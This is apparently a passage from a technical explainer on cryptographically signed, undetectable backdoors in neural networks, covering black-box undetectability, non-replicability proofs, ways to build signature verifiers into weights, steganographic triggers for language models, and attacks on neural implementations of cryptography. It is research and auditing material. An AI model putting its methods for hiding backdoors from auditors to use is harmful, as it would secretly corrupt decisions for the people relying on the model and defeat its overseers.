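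A maker who wants cryptographic protection therefore has to put the check into the model some other way, as the signature construction does. Kaneko's theorem is about recovering the rule and does not cover how easily a defender can notice that a poisoned model has a backdoor.

### Information outside the outputs

A model's use of time, memory and electricity can also leak information. The black-box proof doesn't cover these leaks, which are called side channels. A backdoor discovered in ordinary software in March 2024 shows how much they can matter.

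The backdoor was in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems rely on. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained hidden code that interfered with the OpenSSH server, the program through which administrators log in remotely. According to Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, an analysis published by the security company Kaspersky, the code searched incoming login requests for hidden commands and checked each one against an Ed448 verification key. Only someone with the matching private key could sign a command that the backdoor would carry out. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a study of how the attack came about, also describes access as limited to attackers with a designated private key.

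The signature covered both the command and a fingerprint of the server's public key, so a researcher who recorded a command sent to one server couldn't replay it on another. The signature in the loan classifier covers the rest of the application for much the same reason.

When the signature was missing or invalid, the server seemed to carry on as usual. In *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Patrakov (2024) passed on a preliminary analysis by cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded that nobody could write a reliable network scanner for infected servers unless the backdoor had a bug. Someone scanning servers from outside has only black-box access, so they face the same difficulty as the auditor with unlimited queries.

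In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that he found the xz backdoor after noticing that logins on some of his machines had become slow and used a lot of processor time. An attempt to log in as a nonexistent user took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. Both attempts ended with the same "Permission denied" message, so someone who looked only at the outputs would have seen no difference.

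Freund traced the slow logins to a step in which the hidden code searched tables of function names in memory for the function it was designed to replace. The signature check did not cause the delay. The slow logins made him suspicious, and he could confirm his suspicion because he had the software on his own machine, which gave him white-box access.

A signature check in a classifier also requires extra computation, but the bank would have trouble noticing it. Freund knew how long a login should take, whereas the bank has never run the clean model. If Snoogle hosts the classifier on its own servers, the bank can't tell whether a slow answer comes from the model, the hardware or the network. Snoogle could delay every answer until a fixed time had passed to hide the time the check takes. Side channels may reveal a backdoor, but an auditor can't rely on them, and Valsorda thought the xz backdoor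 had been caught by chance.

### Certifying robustness

A classifier is robust if small changes to its inputs don't change its labels. Suppose that a training procedure produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and that a certifier tests classifiers by querying them. If the certifier approves these robust classifiers 99% of the time, it must also approve their backdoored versions at least 99% of the time, minus a negligible amount. Otherwise the certifier could efficiently tell the two apart.

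In the backdoored classifier, every input has a triggered version nearby that gets the wrong label, so a certificate of robustness would be false for every input. A certifier that uses only queries can avoid such mistakes only if it also almost never approves robust classifiers. Better training won't help, because the maker can add a signature check to any classifier, including those produced by future training methods. Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

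If the clean model is robust, no efficient outsider can find an adversarial example in the backdoored one, because finding one would require forging a signature. A more modest certificate, limited to this claim, would be correct, but it would not protect the bank from Snoogle or Snoogle's customers. That protection has to come from other measures, such as altering inputs at run time, which a later section discusses.

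The backdoor may add little if the clean model isn't robust. Bogdanov and colleagues criticise the 2022 paper for not analysing whether outsiders could find adversarial examples as strong as the key holder's. If anyone can get a loan approved by changing a few digits, a customer has no reason to pay Snoogle. Holding the key to the signature construction is therefore most clearly an advantage when the original classifier is robust, which is also when a certifier would be most inclined to approve it.

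A black-box audit shows how a classifier behaves only on the inputs the auditor tries. A triggered input would show the backdoored behavior, but the auditor has no efficient way to find one. This limits one argument in the dispute about how much access auditors should have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access, partly because the results of black-box audits are sure to match how the system would behave in practice.

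Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than queries. They quote a 2021 submission in which Google, lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. The signature backdoor is a counterexample. If the maker has not hidden the verifier, someone who reads the code may find it in an afternoon, while an auditor who relies on queries could search for decades without detecting the backdoor.

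Partial access to the model might help if it includes the internal activity of the network's units, because the verifier does its calculations there. Detailed scores don't help, because on inputs without a valid signature the backdoored model returns exactly the same score as the clean model.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe black-box undetectability as a "relatively weak guarantee". They consider it adequate against an unsuspecting user, who uses the network without examining its weights. A suspicious bank that has the network file can search it for a signature verifier.

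## Why only the key holder can trigger it

Suppose the bank finds the backdoor in the network file, and its records include an application that Snoogle used to trigger the backdoor for a paying customer. Whether the bank or a dishonest clerk can now trigger it with other applications depends on the gate, the part of the model that determines whether an input activates the backdoor. A gate may expose its secret to someone who reads the model, someone who sees a triggered input, or both.

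### Five possible gates

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest gate, a stored password. The model checks the low-order bits of its input for the password. If the password is there, the model returns the output that those bits also specify. Anyone who reads the model or sees a triggered input learns the password.

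A maker can instead store a hash of the password, as websites do with their users' passwords. Kalavasis and colleagues use a pseudorandom generator for this purpose. Both functions are one-way, so reading the model no longer reveals the password if it is long and random. But every triggered input still contains the password, so Snoogle's first customer could copy it into a friend's application.

A keyed checksum is a short string computed from a message and a secret key. With a good one, such as HMAC, seeing the checksum on one application doesn't help anyone work out the checksum on another. But the model has to recompute the checksum to check it, so it must contain the key, and anyone who can read the model can trigger the backdoor on any application. The parity check from the warm-up is weaker than HMAC because triggered inputs reveal its secret, even to someone who can't read the model.

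Signatures keep the secret out of the model, but what the key holder signs also matters. Suppose the model accepts any application that contains a valid signature on the word "approve". Someone who reads the model can't make this signature, but anyone who sees it once can reuse it on every application, as with the hashed password. Only a signature on the application itself stops both people who have read the model and people who have seen an earlier signature from triggering the backdoor with a new application.

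| Gate | Reading the model reveals | One triggered input reveals | Withstands both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored password | The password | The password | No |
| Stored hash of a password | Only the hash | The password | No |
| Keyed checksum | The checksum key | A checksum for that input only | No |
| Signature on a fixed message | The verification key and the message | A signature that works on every input | No |
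| Signature on the input | The verification key | A signature for that input only | Yes |

A designer can easily build the fixed-message gate by accident. The image backdoor in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* uses a signature on the image's true label and a short text that the attacker chooses. The attacker writes the text, label and signature as a stamp in the lowest bits of fixed regions of the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour images, a valid stamp cut accuracy from 92.29% to 0.80%, and a stamp in the wrong place had no effect.

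But the verifier doesn't check the rest of the image. Someone with one triggered image could copy the lowest bit of every colour value into another image, and the signature would still be valid. The model would then choose the class numbered one below the signed label, so bits copied from a triggered image of class 5 would make it classify any image as class 4. The paper restates the theorem that signature backdoors are non-replicable, but the theorem applies only if the signature covers the rest of the input.

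Kalavasis and colleagues combine a hashed password, which helps to hide the backdoor, with a signature on the high-order bits of the input, which makes it non-replicable. The circuit they describe contains only the public key and the hash, so someone who inspected it would learn neither the signing key nor the password. They nevertheless say that the maker must obfuscate the network (rewrite it so that nobody can understand it) to hide the signature scheme's secret key. Inspection would reveal the secret key if the circuit used a keyed checksum instead of a signature.

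### What counts as replication

Goldwasser and colleagues define non-replicability by comparing two imaginary worlds.

- In the real world, the attacker holds the backdoored model and can send inputs to the key holder, who returns a triggered version of each. The attacker may make polynomially many requests and choose each one in the light of earlier answers.
- In the ideal world, the attacker holds the backdoored model and nothing else.

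In both worlds, the attacker tries to produce two inputs x\* and x̃\* that lie within distance γ of each other but get different labels. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient real-world attacker, there is an efficient ideal-world attacker such that

$$\Pr[\text{real-world attacker wins}] - \Pr[\text{ideal-world attacker wins}] \le \text{negl}(n).$$

Triggered inputs may therefore raise the attacker's chance of winning by at most a negligible amount.

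The definition compares two chances because an attacker may be able to win without any triggered inputs. If the clean model has ordinary adversarial examples, an attacker can search for them, and a pair found this way wins whether or not the attacker has seen triggered inputs. Suppose such a search succeeds 90% of the time. A definition that required every attacker to fail would reject every backdoor in this model, including one whose triggered inputs revealed nothing useful. The comparative definition only requires that triggered inputs don't raise the chance of success noticeably above what an attacker could achieve with the model alone.

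If the clean model is robust, the ideal-world attacker almost never wins, so even an outsider who has bought thousands of triggered applications can't find a new small change that reverses a decision.

The definition also has to specify what makes x\* new, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that it is not enough to require that the attacker never sent x\* to the key holder. Suppose a customer buys a triggered application x̃₁, which the model approves, and flips one bit of its signature. The signature is now invalid, so the model will probably refuse the altered application. The two versions are very close but get different labels, and the customer never sent the altered one to Snoogle, so the customer would win under this rule without learning how to trigger anything. A triggered greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 bits, so an attacker could try pairing it with 6,272 versions that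 each differ from it by one bit.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require x̃\*, the second input of the pair, to differ from every triggered input the attacker has received. Read literally, this rule still leaves a gap for classifiers that return a label. The attacker can swap the two inputs so that the triggered input comes first, and the rule no longer excludes the pair. If the clean classifier were robust, an attacker could then always win in the real world but almost never in the ideal world, so even the signature backdoor would fail the definition. Kalavasis and colleagues repeat the rule unchanged.

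This is a mistake in the wording, not a weakness in the construction. The proof below uses a corrected rule, under which neither input in the pair can be a triggered input the attacker has received.

### The proof

The proof shows that an ideal-world attacker can generate by itself everything a real-world attacker gets from the key holder. Let A be any efficient real-world attacker, and let h̃ be the backdoored model, built from a clean classifier h and a verification key vk.

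1. Suppose A wins with a pair in which at least one input contains a valid signature. The rule excludes every triggered input A has received, so A has produced a message and signature that nobody gave it.
2. As in the black-box proof, anyone could use such an A to win the signature game. This time the forger builds h̃ with the referee's vk and gives A the whole model. Each time A requests a triggered input, the forger asks the referee for the signature. If the scheme is strongly unforgeable, A can therefore win in this way with at most negligible probability.
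3. In almost every win, then, neither input contains a valid signature. The model applies h to both, which means that A has found an ordinary adversarial example of the clean classifier.
4. Now consider an ideal-world attacker, B, which holds h̃ but can't ask for triggered inputs. B runs Gen to make its own keys, sk′ and vk′. It replaces vk in the model with vk′ and gives the altered model, h̃′, to A. When A requests a triggered input, B signs it with sk′.
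5. A wins against h̃′ exactly as often as it would in the real world. The maker of h̃ also drew its keys at random, and training h did not involve them, so nothing about vk′ could tell A that B has replaced the key.
6. B hands in A's pair as its own. If neither input contains a valid signature, h̃ and h̃′ both give h's answers, so a pair that wins against h̃′ also wins against h̃. The exceptions would require A to forge a signature under vk′ or under vk, which A never saw.

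B therefore wins at least as often as A does, minus a negligible amount, as the definition requires.

B never learns the original signing key or triggers the original backdoor. It only has to give A convincing triggered inputs for some model with the same clean classifier, h, and it can make them because it chose that model's keys. If A needs to study triggered inputs to succeed, B can supply as many as A wants. Unless A forges a signature, it can only find weaknesses that h already had.

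The first two steps require strong unforgeability. Without it, A might win just by altering the signature on an old triggered application. The applicant, loan amount and requested decision would stay the same, but the altered application would let an attacker get past a bank that blocked exact copies of known triggered applications.

### Near-copies and text

The proof also assumes that every bit of the input belongs to either the signed message or the signature. An implementation can easily break this condition. The network that Kalavasis and colleagues describe takes real numbers as inputs but processes them only to a fixed precision. Anyone who has an input that triggers the backdoor can change a digit beyond that precision to get a formally new input that should still trigger it.

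An error-correcting code would let the backdoor survive small changes to a triggered image, such as compression, but by design it would also let outsiders make slightly altered copies that still work. Such a backdoor would fail the strict definition, even if nobody could move the trigger to a different image. A suitable definition would have to treat all sufficiently close copies as the same triggered input.

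Hiding the trigger is even harder in text, because a prompt for a language model has no low-order bits to overwrite. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest using steganography, which conceals one message inside another. In their example, the usual spelling of a word can stand for 0 and a common typo for 1. They hide only a fixed secret string, without a signature, so anyone who decodes one triggered prompt can reuse the string. They leave non-replicability for language models to future work. At one bit per word, a 512-bit signature would take 512 words, about half of them misspelled.

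### Replay, theft and resale

The definition doesn't count an exact copy of a triggered input as a new one. No gate of this kind can stop a replay, because the classifier is a fixed function with no memory and gives the copy the same answer as the original.

An outsider gains little by replaying a loan application, because the copy contains the same name, address and amount. Replay is more useful against a classifier that screens uploaded images for forbidden content. Once the key holder has altered an image to trigger the backdoor and get it past the classifier, anyone who saves the file can upload it again.

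The bank could prevent replays by adding a field to each application before the model sees it. If the field holds the date, a signature made for one day will fail on any other. If it holds an unpredictable reference number, even Snoogle can't sign the application in advance.

Backdoor makes a new pair of keys for each model it produces. If Snoogle instead gave several banks models with the same verification key and input format, a customer could replay one triggered application at all of them.

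Theft of the signing key is more serious. The proof assumes that the key stays secret. An Ed25519 signing key is only 32 bytes long, so it is easy to copy, and a thief who has it can do everything Snoogle can. Nobody can tell the thief's signatures from Snoogle's. Snoogle can't cancel the stolen key remotely, because the bank's model will accept signatures made with it until somebody changes the verification key in the model. The signing key is never part of a triggered input, though, so customers who use the backdoor don't learn it, as they would learn a stored password.

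This difference lets Snoogle keep selling its profile-cleaning service. If the trigger were a password, the first customer could undercut Snoogle by reselling it to everyone else. Because Snoogle sells signatures instead, each new application requires another purchase. Customers can't avoid this by pooling their purchases, because together they are equivalent to one real-world attacker who makes more requests. Snoogle loses this control only if it hands over the signing key, since whoever receives the key can serve other customers or pass it on.

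This argument doesn't apply to every undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction hides the backdoor in a network's random weights, and anyone who sees a single triggered input can make more of them, as the section on hiding backdoors explains.

### Triggered inputs as evidence

Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone with the verification key can recognise a triggered input by its valid signature. If the bank finds this key in the model, it can run Verify on its whole log without querying the model. At the earlier estimate of 2⁻¹²⁸ per application, a log of a million ordinary applications has about a 3 in 10³³ chance of containing an accidental match.

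A match also shows which decision the key holder wanted, because the signed bit y encodes whether to approve or deny. The bank can then spoil the signature and resubmit the application to see roughly what the clean model would have decided. This lets investigators separate loans the backdoor secured from those the model would have approved anyway. An ordinary adversarial example provides no such proof, since an applicant can claim the odd cents in the loan amount were a coincidence.

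A keyed checksum would be much weaker evidence than a digital signature. Once the bank had read the checksum key in the model, it could make triggered applications itself, and Snoogle could accuse the bank of inventing them. The bank can't make a valid signature, so an outside investigator doesn't have to trust the bank's word that it didn't invent the applications.

Only someone with the verification key can run this kind of check. An auditor limited to queries doesn't have the key, and obfuscation may hide it even from someone who has the model.

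A valid signature also doesn't establish who was responsible. It proves that somebody with the signing key prepared the application, but they could have done so without the applicant's knowledge, because the signature covers the applicant's name and not their consent. The verification key doesn't identify Snoogle either. A bank employee could have added a backdoor after delivery, so investigators would need a trustworthy copy of the model as Snoogle supplied it. If they found a signing key on Snoogle's computers, they could sign a test application and see whether it triggered the backdoor in the bank's model. Snoogle might reply that somebody else had stolen and used the key, but it would still have to explain why its loan classifier checked signatures.

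## Whether signature verification can be written into network weights

The verifier can run as an ordinary program next to the classifier, as it does in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. But a bank that orders a neural network expects a file of weights, and Snoogle would struggle to explain any cryptographic code that came with it. To avoid having to explain it, Snoogle has to build the verifier from the same kind of units as the rest of the network.

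### Logic gates from single units

Goldwasser and colleagues start with threshold units, also called perceptrons. A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold b and 0 if it doesn't:

$$f(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k \ge b, \qquad f(x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

A single unit is enough for each of the basic logic gates:

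| Gate | Weights | Threshold b | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 2 | both inputs are 1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 1 | at least one input is 1 |
| NOT | −1 | 0 | the input is 0 |
| Repeat | 1 | 1 | the input is 1 |

For inputs of a fixed length, any verification program is equivalent to a Boolean circuit, a set of such gates wired together without loops. The maker replaces each gate with a unit and puts it in the layer that matches its position in the circuit. If a later layer needs a bit, a chain of Repeat units carries it there, which makes the network wider but not deeper. A circuit whose longest path has d gates therefore becomes a network with d layers. Kalavasis and colleagues also convert networks to circuits, because they obfuscate a network by way of a circuit.

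Some simple functions, such as the parity of two bits, need more than one unit. Parity is 1 for the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), so each weight would have to be at least the threshold b. It is 0 for (0,0), so b must be positive. But then the two weights sum to at least 2b, which is more than b, and the unit would wrongly output 1 for (1,1).

Two threshold units can add three bits, p, q and r. One unit computes the carry, which is 1 if p + q + r ≥ 2. The other computes the last digit of the sum, which is 1 if p + q + r − 2 × carry ≥ 1. For 1 + 1 + 1, the carry is 1 and the last digit is also 1, since 3 − 2 = 1. This gives 11, which is 3 in binary. Chains of these pairs can add long numbers and, with AND units, multiply them, which is most of what verifying a signature requires.

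An image classifier receives pixel values instead of bits, so the network also has to extract the bits that hold the signature. For a brightness of 181, a unit tests whether the value is at least 128. It is, so the next unit subtracts 128 and tests whether the remaining 53 is at least 64. Eight such steps give 10110101, the binary form of 181, and the last digit is the bit used for verification.

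### The selector

The selector combines the verifier with the classifier. It receives the clean label a, the requested label r and the verifier's result s, each as a bit, and computes

$$(a \text{ AND NOT } s) \ \text{ OR } \ (r \text{ AND } s).$$

If s = 0, the second bracket is 0 and the output is a. If s = 1, the first bracket is 0 and the output is r. A single unit with weight 1 for a, weight −1 for s and threshold 1 computes the first bracket. An AND unit computes the second, and a third unit combines them with OR. Repeat units carry r from the input to the selector and delay whichever of a and s is ready first.

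The maker can also modify the classifier's last unit instead of adding layers after it. This unit compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The maker gives it two more inputs, "r AND s" with a huge positive weight and "s AND NOT r" with an equally huge negative one, where r is the requested label and s is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. When the verifier rejects, both inputs are 0 and the unit works as before. When it accepts, exactly one of them is 1, and its weight outweighs the rest of the sum and forces the requested label.

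For a classifier that returns a score h between −1 and +1, the selector can use the ReLU, a unit that returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{ReLU}(h + 1 - 2s) + 2\,(r \text{ AND } s) - 1.$$

With s = 0, this is h + 1 − 1 = h. With s = 1, the ReLU's input is h − 1, which is never positive, so the ReLU returns 0. The output is then +1 if r = 1 and −1 if r = 0. This selector relies on s being exactly 0 or 1. If s were 0.1, the score of an ordinary application could drop by 0.2.

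### How large a real verifier is

By a rough count, a network that verifies Ed25519 signatures, which are 512 bits long, needs nearly 900 million threshold units and about 2.6 billion weights. Verification is mostly arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, and takes around 4,500 multiplications of 255-bit numbers. Long multiplication of two such numbers requires 255 × 255 = 65,025 products of single bits and about as many one-bit additions. Each product takes one threshold unit and each addition takes two, so one multiplication takes about 195,000 units.

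This estimate could be several times too high or too low. Faster multiplication methods would reduce it, but adding the parts it leaves out would increase it. These are the hash function, the steps that keep numbers within range, and all the Repeat units.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 8 billion weights, and the largest model in the same family has 405 billion. The verifier would therefore be a small fraction of a large language model. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has only about 25 million weights, so the verifier would be around a hundred times its size.

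Depth is a more serious problem. Many of the 4,500 multiplications need the result of an earlier one, so they can't all happen at once. Each multiplication takes dozens of layers, and the complete verifier would have tens of thousands, compared with tens or hundreds in ordinary networks. A bank that expected a 50-layer classifier could become suspicious from the number of layers alone. The next section covers hiding the verifier more generally.

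### Moving the work into the signature

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a maker can add a non-replicable signature backdoor to any network of depth d, provided the input is large enough, and that the resulting network has depth max(c, d) for some fixed number c. Because c doesn't depend on the classifier or the length of the signature, depth need not be an obstacle in principle.

The key holder does the verification in advance so that the network doesn't have to repeat the calculation. The key holder signs the input as usual, runs the verification circuit on the signed input, and records the output of every gate. This record, called a transcript, becomes part of a new, longer signature. The network only checks that each recorded bit follows from the bits that feed into it and that the final gate accepts.

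These checks can all take place at the same time, because the transcript already contains every intermediate result. Suppose the transcript claims that g is the output of an AND gate with inputs p and q. The claim is correct exactly when

$$p + q \ge 2g \quad \text{and} \quad p + q \le 1 + g.$$

The first condition requires both inputs to be 1 if g = 1, and the second requires at least one of them to be 0 if g = 0. Each condition is a weighted sum compared with a threshold, so a single unit can test it. Similar pairs of conditions work for OR, NOT and the two adding units. One layer can therefore check every gate, and a single unit in the next layer can combine the results with AND. For M results, this unit has M weights of 1 and a threshold of M.

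The longer signature is no easier to forge than the original. Once the message and that original signature are fixed, every gate has only one correct output, so changing any bit of the transcript makes a check fail. An outsider who produced a new valid transcript would also have produced a new valid message-signature pair for the original scheme.

But the transcript has to fit into the input. For Ed25519, the earlier count gives nearly 900 million recorded bits. A 12-megapixel colour photograph with 8 bits per colour has only 288 million bits, of which 36 million are lowest bits, so the transcript is about three times the size of the whole photograph. A signature scheme with a much smaller verification circuit would help, but the maker would still need more input bits to reduce the number of network layers. The theorem shows that a shallow verifier exists, but not that the transcript for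 a standard scheme would fit in a photograph.

### A lattice verifier with four layers

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a lattice-based scheme by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert whose verification is shallow without a transcript. Its security depends on how hard it is to find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

The message m and the signature σ are both strings of bits. The verifier multiplies every bit of m by every bit of σ and writes the products as a list, m ⊗ σ. The verification key contains a table of whole numbers B and a list of targets y. The signature is valid if

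$$B\,(m \otimes \sigma) = y \pmod q,$$

where q is a power of two and "mod q" means that multiples of q don't count. For any fixed message, these are linear equations in the bits of σ. They would be easy to solve if σ could contain arbitrary whole numbers. The difficulty comes from the requirement that every entry be 0 or 1. The signing key is extra information about B that makes such solutions easy to find.

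Forgers can't even find approximate solutions, in which each equation may be off by up to a fixed fraction α of q. The network can therefore accept approximate solutions too, which is convenient for a device that computes with limited precision. It has four layers:

1. AND units compute all the products in m ⊗ σ.
2. For each row of B, a unit computes the weighted sum of the products, subtracts the target to get a residue z, and returns sin(πz/q).
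3. Threshold units test whether each sine lies between −sin(πα) and sin(πα).
4. One unit combines the results with AND.

The sine replaces a long division because it is zero when z is a multiple of q and close to zero when z is close to a multiple of q. The network therefore does not need to compute how many multiples of q to remove.

In a toy version, q is 8, the tolerance α is 1/8 (so a residue may be off by at most 1), and the key is

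$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 5 & -1 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the message m = (1,1) and the signature σ = (1,0), the products are (1,0,1,0), and the three rows give 2, −1 and 2, which match the targets. With σ = (0,1), the products are (0,1,0,1), and the rows give 5, 4 and 3, none of which matches its target.

| Signature | Residues | Distance from a multiple of 8 | Size of the sine | Tests | Result |
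|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | pass, pass, pass | Accepted |
| (0,1) | 3, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 0.92, 0.92, 0.38 | fail, fail, pass | Rejected |

The limit for the sine is sin(π/8), or about 0.38, so the last residue of the second signature barely passes, but the other two fail.

This toy example has no security, because a two-bit signature has only four possible values and anyone can try them all. An attacker may not need to try all four, because the signature (1,0) is also valid for the message (1,0), giving residues of 0, 1 and 0, all within the tolerance.

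Adding this verifier to a network of depth d gives a network of depth max(d, 4), and Goldwasser and colleagues say that it adds little overhead to a large network. That is clearly true of depth, but width depends on the sizes involved. With a 1,000-bit message and a 20,000-bit signature, about the length of the shortest ML-DSA signature, the first layer needs 20 million AND units. With 500 equations, the second layer could have up to 10 billion weights, more than all of Llama 3.1 8B. A maker could shorten a long message by hashing it before signing, but the network would then need more layers to compute the hash.

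### Inputs that are not bits

The translation into gates guarantees the right answer only when every input is 0 or 1, but a network can also take inputs such as 0.3 or −7. For example, an AND unit with a threshold of 2 outputs 1 when its inputs are 2 and 0, although neither input is 1. With threshold units, this is easy to fix by adding a layer that converts each input to a bit by testing whether it is at least 0.5.

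Modern networks rarely use threshold units, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so the training program cannot determine how to adjust the weight. Many use ReLUs instead, whose output changes gradually. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to cryptography in such networks in *Deep Neural Cryptography*. Schneier (2025) had drawn attention to an early version of that paper, *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*, in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*.

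In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk about the same work, Shamir says that Goldwasser and colleagues considered only inputs of 0 and 1. He calls their result technically correct but says that they "missed all the fun".

The direct translation uses what Shamir calls corner functions. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) returns 1 for the bits 101 and 0 for the other seven combinations of three bits. Adding up such units gives any function of a few bits. The parity of two bits, for example, becomes

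$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

which is simply the distance between x₁ and x₂. It is correct for bits, but for 0.3 and 0 it returns 0.3.

A corner function is also the natural way to check a stored password, and real-valued inputs make it disastrously weak. Suppose the password is 101. An attacker starts with 0.5 in every position and adds 3 to one position at a time:

- The input (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 2.5, so the first bit is 1.
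- The input (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) gives 0, so the second bit is 0.
- The input (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) gives 2.5, so the third bit is 1.

This search takes n queries for an n-bit password, instead of about 2ⁿ. An attacker who can see whether the unit's output is positive can find a 128-bit password with 128 of these queries, though no feasible number of ordinary queries would find it. Limiting every input to the range from 0 to 1 stops this particular search, because the unit then responds only very close to the correct corner.

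#### Attacks on AES

Gerault and colleagues tested their ideas on AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data with a secret key. AES begins by XORing each input bit x with a key bit k, and a direct translation into a neural network computes this as the distance between x and k. The attacker submits x = 0.01 and then x = −0.01. If k = 0, the distance is 0.01 both times, so the outputs match. If k = 1, the distances are 0.99 and 1.01, and the outputs usually differ. Repeating this for every position reveals all 128 bits of the key.

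Limiting inputs to the range from 0 to 1 rules out −0.01, but the attacker can instead use the next step of AES, which replaces each group of eight bits with another group from a fixed table. In the direct translation, changing the inputs slightly changes the output bits that are 1 but not those that are 0. Only one input to the table gives eight zeros, so if the attacker finds a plaintext for which none of the eight output bits change, the table must have received that input. Comparing that input with the plaintext gives eight key bits.

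Both attacks recovered the full key in the demonstration released with *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026). The simple attack used 512 pairs of inputs and the attack on limited inputs used 4,096. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kim, 2026) reports a 100% success rate over 1,000 random keys for each of the three AES key lengths.

#### What this means for a signature check

A signature verifier contains no secret key, so these attacks cannot extract one from it. But the verifier might wrongly accept fractional "bits" that don't encode a valid signature.

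The threshold units in the lattice scheme's original design prevent an attack that uses fractional signature values. If a maker replaced the AND units in the first layer with ReLU(mᵢ + σⱼ − 1), these values would pass through whenever the message bit was 1. For example, no pair of bits solves 3σ₁ + 5σ₂ = 4 (mod 8), because the four possible pairs give 0, 3, 5 and 8, but σ = (0.5, 0.5) solves it exactly. With the ReLU units, an outsider who had the verification key could look for such fractional solutions using standard methods for linear equations and inequalities, instead of solving the hard problem that protects the scheme.

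Whether an attacker can submit fractions depends on how they reach the network. An ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so a customer who uploads a photograph can't choose a brightness of 180.5. A bank that has the network file can feed any numbers to the input layer, and so can an auditor who queries the network directly.

#### The repair and its limits

Shamir points out that no continuous network can turn every input into exactly 0 or 1. As an input moves from 0 to 1, a continuous output has to pass through the values in between. The repair therefore rounds most inputs and blanks the output for the rest. It uses two functions, each built from a few ReLUs:

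- Step is 0 for inputs up to 1/3 and 1 for inputs from 2/3, and rises steadily in between.
- Mask is 0 for inputs up to 0 and from 1. It is 1 between 1/3 and 2/3, and changes steadily in the remaining gaps.

| Input | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The network runs the cryptographic calculation on the stepped inputs, limits the outputs to between 0 and 1, subtracts the sum of all the masks, and replaces anything negative with 0. An input that Step fails to turn into a bit has a mask of 1, which forces every output to 0. If all the inputs are bits, the masks are 0 and the subtraction leaves the outputs unchanged.

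For a signature check, the repair restores the original guarantee. If the repaired verifier outputs anything above 0, every input rounds to a proper bit and the rounded signature is valid. Anyone who finds fractional values that activate the backdoor can therefore round them to get an ordinary forgery. Otherwise, the verifier returns exactly 0 and the selector leaves the clean score unchanged, so the black-box proof also covers queries with fractional values.

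The remaining gap is that changing a single 1 in a triggered input to 0.9 gives a mask of 0.3 and a verifier output of 0.7, which still changes the score. The altered input is another of the near-copies that complicate the strict definition of non-replicability.

The repair adds a constant number of layers and a number of units proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. In the benchmark released with *Deep Neural Cryptography*, it slowed AES encryption by 2.8% for one 128-bit block and by 0.3% for 10,000 blocks. The repaired network processed 10,000 blocks in 11 milliseconds, compared with 539 milliseconds for a run of GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. These timings don't carry over to signatures. In the direct translation, the table lookups that dominate AES take about 164,000 units per block, and the estimate for Ed25519 is more than 5,000 times as large.

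The security proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses this difference to recover the key from the repaired version of AES-128 with 128 chosen queries. The attack relies on an input that the defence fails to round to a bit. Such an input exists in all four number formats tested, so higher precision doesn't help.

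This can happen with very large inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between about 2.1 million and 4.2 million are 0.25 apart. Step subtracts 1/3 and 2/3 separately from its input, then multiplies the difference between the results by 3. For an input of 2,100,000, the computer rounds the two results to 2,099,999.75 and 2,099,999.25. Their difference is 0.5 instead of 1/3, so Step returns 1.5, which is not a bit, and Mask still returns 0.

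Kim and Lee block their attack by first limiting every input to the range from 0 to 1. They leave open whether anyone can prove the whole construction secure in finite precision. A maker who used ReLUs would therefore have a proof only for an idealised network, and would have to trust that no other rounding error activates the backdoor in the real one.

### Installing a verifier and learning one

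In all these constructions, the maker calculates the verifier's weights and writes them into the network instead of training them. Training probably could not produce the same result.

Shamir says that researchers have repeatedly tried to train a network to compute AES from pairs of plaintexts and ciphertexts, and have always failed. The networks can memorise the training pairs but can't handle new inputs, because a good cipher destroys the simple patterns that training depends on. However, these attempts involved encryption, which is a different task from verifying a signature.

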